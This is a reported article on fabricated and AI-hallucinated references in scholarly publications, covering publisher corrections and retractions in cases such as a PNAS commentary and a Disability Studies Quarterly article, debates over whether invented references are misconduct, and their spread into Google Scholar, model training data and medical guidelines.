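The article on bowel surgery shows how correction can go wrong. Its author told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong draft, and supplied a new list of 21 references, of which reporters could verify only four. A third list had 25 references that all appeared to be real, but she said that the article's claims had not changed. If an author can replace every reference without changing the text, the new references may be there only to replace the old ones.

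A nonexistent reference matters less in the background of a laboratory study than in a review article, which is built from the works it cites. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, propose treating nonexistent references as research misconduct when they serve as data that directly support the conclusions, as they can in reviews and studies of citation patterns. They argue that the author has fabricated data in those cases.

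False alarms do the most harm under a strict policy, because someone could lose a publication or be barred from arXiv for a year by mistake. Checking references by hand reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. *Nature*'s reporters, for example, could not verify some articles said to be in regional, non-English journals. A rule against unverifiable references would therefore most affect authors who cite such journals.

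If authors are allowed to correct their papers, a false alarm wastes only the time they spend answering a query. But a journal that sent out every flag from today's checkers could query an author about half the references in an accurate list, and authors who get many pointless queries may stop taking them seriously. They may also assume that unflagged references are sound, which would leave in any fakes the software missed.

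Editors can avoid some of these problems by asking for a copy of the cited work before deciding on a penalty. Authors who have read the work can often provide one, even if no database lists it. If they can't, the editor has good reason to check the other references, and can search the cited journal's archive before rejecting the paper.

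## Correcting papers and databases after publication

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 biomedical papers with fabricated references when Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. About 45 papers had a correction, retraction or other notice.

Most of the publishers probably didn't know about the fakes. The audit may have been the first time anyone looked for many of them, and some of the papers had been out for only weeks. The 98.4% is therefore better evidence that fakes go unnoticed than that publishers ignore complaints. Rechecking the same papers would show what publishers did once they knew, but such counts are difficult because research-integrity databases have no separate category for fabricated references, which Topaz and colleagues have asked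 for.

Volunteers do much of the searching. Michał Wójcik, a research-integrity specialist, has found more than 500 papers citing DOIs that lead nowhere or to the wrong work. He checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. The five publishers in the *Nature* sample told Naddaf and Quill that they would investigate the flagged publications.

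### What publishers did in known cases

In January 2026, Guillaume Cabanac, a specialist in fabricated papers, reported on PubPeer the paper on the carbon emissions of dental practices that cited him for a work he hadn't written. In March the journal corrected the reference to point to his real preprint. Brett Duane, a co-author of the paper, told Naddaf and Quill that the corrupted reference got in by accident during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. Readers can now find the cited work, but the correction doesn't show that the preprint supports the statement it is cited for.

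Springer Nature retracted the book *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced* in 2025. After a reader's tip, Retraction Watch had checked 18 of its 46 references and found that two-thirds of those did not exist or had substantial errors. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) excerpted that report in early July. The publisher then failed to verify 25 of the 46 references and announced that it and the series editor "no longer have confidence in the reliability of this book", according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations* (2025). The retraction did not depend on whether the author had used a language model, which he had not answered when asked.

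The case at *Disability Studies Quarterly* began when a reader emailed to say that an article credited them with a work they had not written. *Editors' Introduction* (Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch, 2026) reports that the editors then checked all 117 footnotes, found five more apparent hallucinations and retracted the article. The author confirmed using AI to generate a list of references to bolster the citations. The editors also wrote to the scholars the article had falsely cited. One of them, Sarah Richardson, told Retraction Watch that she suspects most hallucinated citations are never discovered.

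All six false references were added to the article after the first round of peer review, so a reviewer who looked up every reference in the first version would have missed them. The journal now requires a DOI link for every citation that has one, which lets copy editors check the final list.

A fake can also replace a reference to a real work that the author knows. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain, nine months after publishing it. Its two authors said they had asked Microsoft Copilot to format references from a list of PubMed numbers and had not checked the result, according to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. If the authors' account is right, they probably started with real articles, and ordinary reference software could have converted the numbers safely. The commentary also contained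 an AI-generated figure, which broke the journal's rules.

Sometimes the editors who would normally investigate a paper are its authors. In May 2026 the two editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* and their deputy published an editorial on academic freedom. Retraction Watch found that at least nine of its 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three for details and retracted the editorial on 12 November because their answers did not settle the matter (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026).

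The *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, a Springer Nature title, has a similar conflict of interest. In November 2025 it published a paper criticising PubPeer, with its editor-in-chief as last author. One reference credited Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with a nonexistent article in *Nature*. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reports that the publisher flagged the paper within two weeks. Its follow-up, *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026), reports that the publisher had still not updated the article.

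| Publication | Faulty references | Authors' explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental paper | 1 reported | Corrupted suggestion from a language model | Correction |
| *Disability Studies Quarterly* article | 6, in 117 footnotes | AI-generated list to bolster the citations | Retraction |
| Education editorial | At least 9 of 31 | Did not satisfy the publisher | Retraction |
| Machine-learning book | 25 of 46 | No answer about AI use | Retraction |
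| *PNAS* commentary | Most of a dozen or so | Copilot formatted the list | Retraction |

Journalists are more likely to report bad cases than routine corrections, so these examples can't show how often publishers choose retraction. They do show that editors consider more than the number of fake citations, since the journal withdrew the disability-studies article over about one in 20 of its footnotes.

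### Correct, warn or retract

An editor who confirms that a reference does not exist has three main options. The editor can correct the paper by removing or replacing the reference, without retracting the paper. The editor can also publish an expression of concern to warn readers about a possible problem, often while an investigation continues. The third option is to retract the paper, which means that readers should not rely on it, though it usually stays online, labeled as retracted.

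In a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of JAMA journals, argue that journals should retract any paper that contains a fabricated reference. They expect the threat of retraction to make authors check their reference lists. Some readers of Retraction Watch agreed, and one commented that a fabricated reference proves the authors had neither read the cited works nor written the paper.

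That inference is too strong. The *PNAS* authors may have read the articles whose references Copilot then garbled, and one bad reference is weak evidence of who wrote the rest of a paper. A retraction also takes the paper's sound results out of use. If *Nature*'s extrapolation is roughly right, the rule would require publishers to retract more than 110,000 publications from 2025 alone.

David Resnik, a research-ethics specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, would decide by the role the reference plays in supporting a study's results. Suppose a laboratory paper cites an invented article to show that a disease is common. Deleting the reference would not change the experiment. But if the paper took its drug dose or comparison figures from the invented article, its results would depend on numbers with no known source.

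Topaz takes much the same view. He would retract a paper when invented references are central to its conclusions, but thinks correction may be fairer when one or two are incidental. Of the papers his team flagged, 91% had only one or two invented references. But the audit covered only references with a PMID, so some of those papers may contain more. An editor should check the whole list before choosing a correction, as the disability-studies editors did when one fake was reported and they found six.

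Springer Nature also checks the authors' explanation, and corrects a paper if its authors can document the error and show that the rest is reliable. This is sensible, because an editor can't judge from one faulty reference how careful the authors were elsewhere. But it disadvantages authors who kept no drafts or chat records.

Resnik's test seems the best starting point because it is based on what a reader of the paper needs to know. It takes more work than automatic retraction, since someone who knows the field has to read the paper. The ethics researcher Mohammad Hosseini says that even an incidental fake citation requires a public correction, whether or not the authors disclosed their use of AI.

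The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose advice many journals follow, updated its retraction guidelines in 2025. The guidelines call for retracting work that involves misrepresentation, including the undisclosed use of AI, according to Library Learning Space. They also cover papers whose "peer review or publication process was compromised", for instance by citation manipulation, according to ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*. Neither rule fits a typical hallucinated reference well, because an author can disclose using AI and still leave a fake reference in the list, and citation manipulation usually means adding references to raise somebody's citation count. COPE held a forum on irrelevant, mismatched and fabricated references on 22 June 2026, according to AcademicJobs' *Understanding the COPE Forum and Its Focus on Citation Practices*, but it does not appear to have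 issued a specific rule for them.

Cabanac wants publishers to issue an expression of concern promptly and then decide between correction and retraction. That would help readers during investigations that last months. Springer Nature is introducing these notices for books after carrying out 207 to 217 book investigations a year from 2023 to 2025, up from 124 in 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature to start issuing expressions of concern for books* (2026). Those investigations covered plagiarism, image problems and other faults as well as AI.

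Books are harder to correct than articles. Stephanie Kinnan, who sits on COPE's council, points out that a publisher may have to retract one chapter while the rest of the book is sound. Fake references may also get into books more easily, because reviewers have traditionally read only the proposal and a single chapter. In September 2026, an ecologist couldn't find a rewilding study cited in a 2024 book on restoring industrial land. Wiley is investigating the chapter that cited it, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026).

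### When an invented reference is misconduct

Bauchner and Rivara call a fabricated reference "consistent with research misconduct" in a passage reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Resnik and Hosseini call a fabricated reference data fabrication only when the reference serves as data. References serve as data in a review, which analyses the cited studies, and in a study of citation patterns, which counts the references.

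Suppose a review concludes that a treatment works because eight of ten trials found a benefit, but three of those eight trials do not exist. The real tally is five of seven. The review's author has changed the evidence just as a scientist would by adding three imaginary patients to a table.

The main reply is that hallucinated citations may be unintentional. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the definition of misconduct includes intent, and that an author's institution, not the journal, has to judge it. An author who asks a chatbot to format a reference list may not know that it has changed or added entries. Several researchers interviewed by Naddaf and Quill said that failing to check AI output may show a lack of rigour.

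This reply doesn't excuse every author who meant no harm, because US federal rules on research misconduct cover reckless as well as deliberate fabrication. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten trials and cites them in a review without opening any comes close to recklessness, while someone whose formatting tool altered one title does not. Resnik and Hosseini are convincing about the harm to the evidence, but an investigator would still need to learn how the reference got into the paper before blaming the author.

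A journal can retract a paper as unreliable without finding misconduct, and a university can investigate separately. After a Springer Nature journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong over AI-invented references in December 2025, the corresponding author gave up his post as an associate dean. The University of Hong Kong said it would use its disciplinary procedures to deal with the doctoral student who was first author.

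### Invented works in Google Scholar

An invented title can remain elsewhere after a paper that cites it is corrected. Google Scholar may still have a citation-only entry for it, which can mislead anyone who checks the title there.

Zhao and colleagues took references they could not link to a real publication and checked which ones already appeared in Google Scholar as references in other papers. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. The team required three mentions of such a title in its search, but an author in a hurry may accept a title after finding only one.

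The rise is good evidence that checking a title in Google Scholar is becoming less reliable, but weaker evidence that authors are copying invented references from one another. Google Scholar can create an entry from a single paper's reference list, so more fakes in new papers would produce more entries even if nobody copied any. Two authors could also get the same invented title from the same model. To measure copying, someone would have to trace individual titles and see which later papers took them from earlier ones. Authors do copy bad references, as the spread of the Van der Geer entry showed long before ChatGPT, but how often they copy hallucinated ones is unknown.

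A retraction may not remove these entries either. Springer Nature left the pages of the machine-learning book online with retraction labels and listed the 25 unverifiable references in the notice. The list helps anyone who reads the notice, but a reader who finds one of the titles in a later paper may never see it. Topaz and colleagues want indexing services to attach warnings that stay with a reference wherever it is cited, which would reach that reader. They also want publishers to screen papers already published. At the audit's 91% precision, about one flag in 11 would be wrong, so somebody would have to check each case before contacting the authors.

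### Effects on language models and medicine

Zhao and colleagues suggest that invented references will also feed back into AI, because developers often train language models on open-access papers and future models could learn the fakes. They did not train a model to test this conjecture. They cite an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues in which models got worse as each generation learned from the output of the one before. Training on the research literature is a much milder case, since Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 0.3% of references in August 2025 were invented. Most invented titles probably appear in only one or a few papers, and models recall best what appears many times. The immediate effect on models is therefore likely to be small, though a model could learn to reliably repeat a fake reference that hundreds of authors copied.

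The concern about medicine comes mainly from the *Lancet* team. Doctors follow clinical guidelines, guidelines draw on reviews, and reviews had the higher rate of affected papers in the audit. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* explains that if a guideline relies on a review with invented sources, the evidence for a treatment may be weaker than it looks. Each step is plausible, but the audit only counted references in papers and did not trace their effect on treatment decisions.

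According to one report, from the University of Eastern Finland, some of the invented references from the article with 18 fakes among its 30 references have since been cited elsewhere and appear in systematic reviews that inform care. The report doesn't name the reviews or give an example of a changed recommendation. A careful systematic review should offer some protection, because reviewers have to obtain each study to extract its results, and they can't do that if the study doesn't exist. Narrative reviews and background sections don't include this step.

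The burden on people who search the medical literature is easier to document. Jessica Waite, the hospital librarian who exposed the bowel-surgery article, checked the journal issues where two of its references should have been and found different articles. She told Retraction Watch that such fakes are a problem both for her teaching and for the searches she does to support patient care (*Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references*, 2026).
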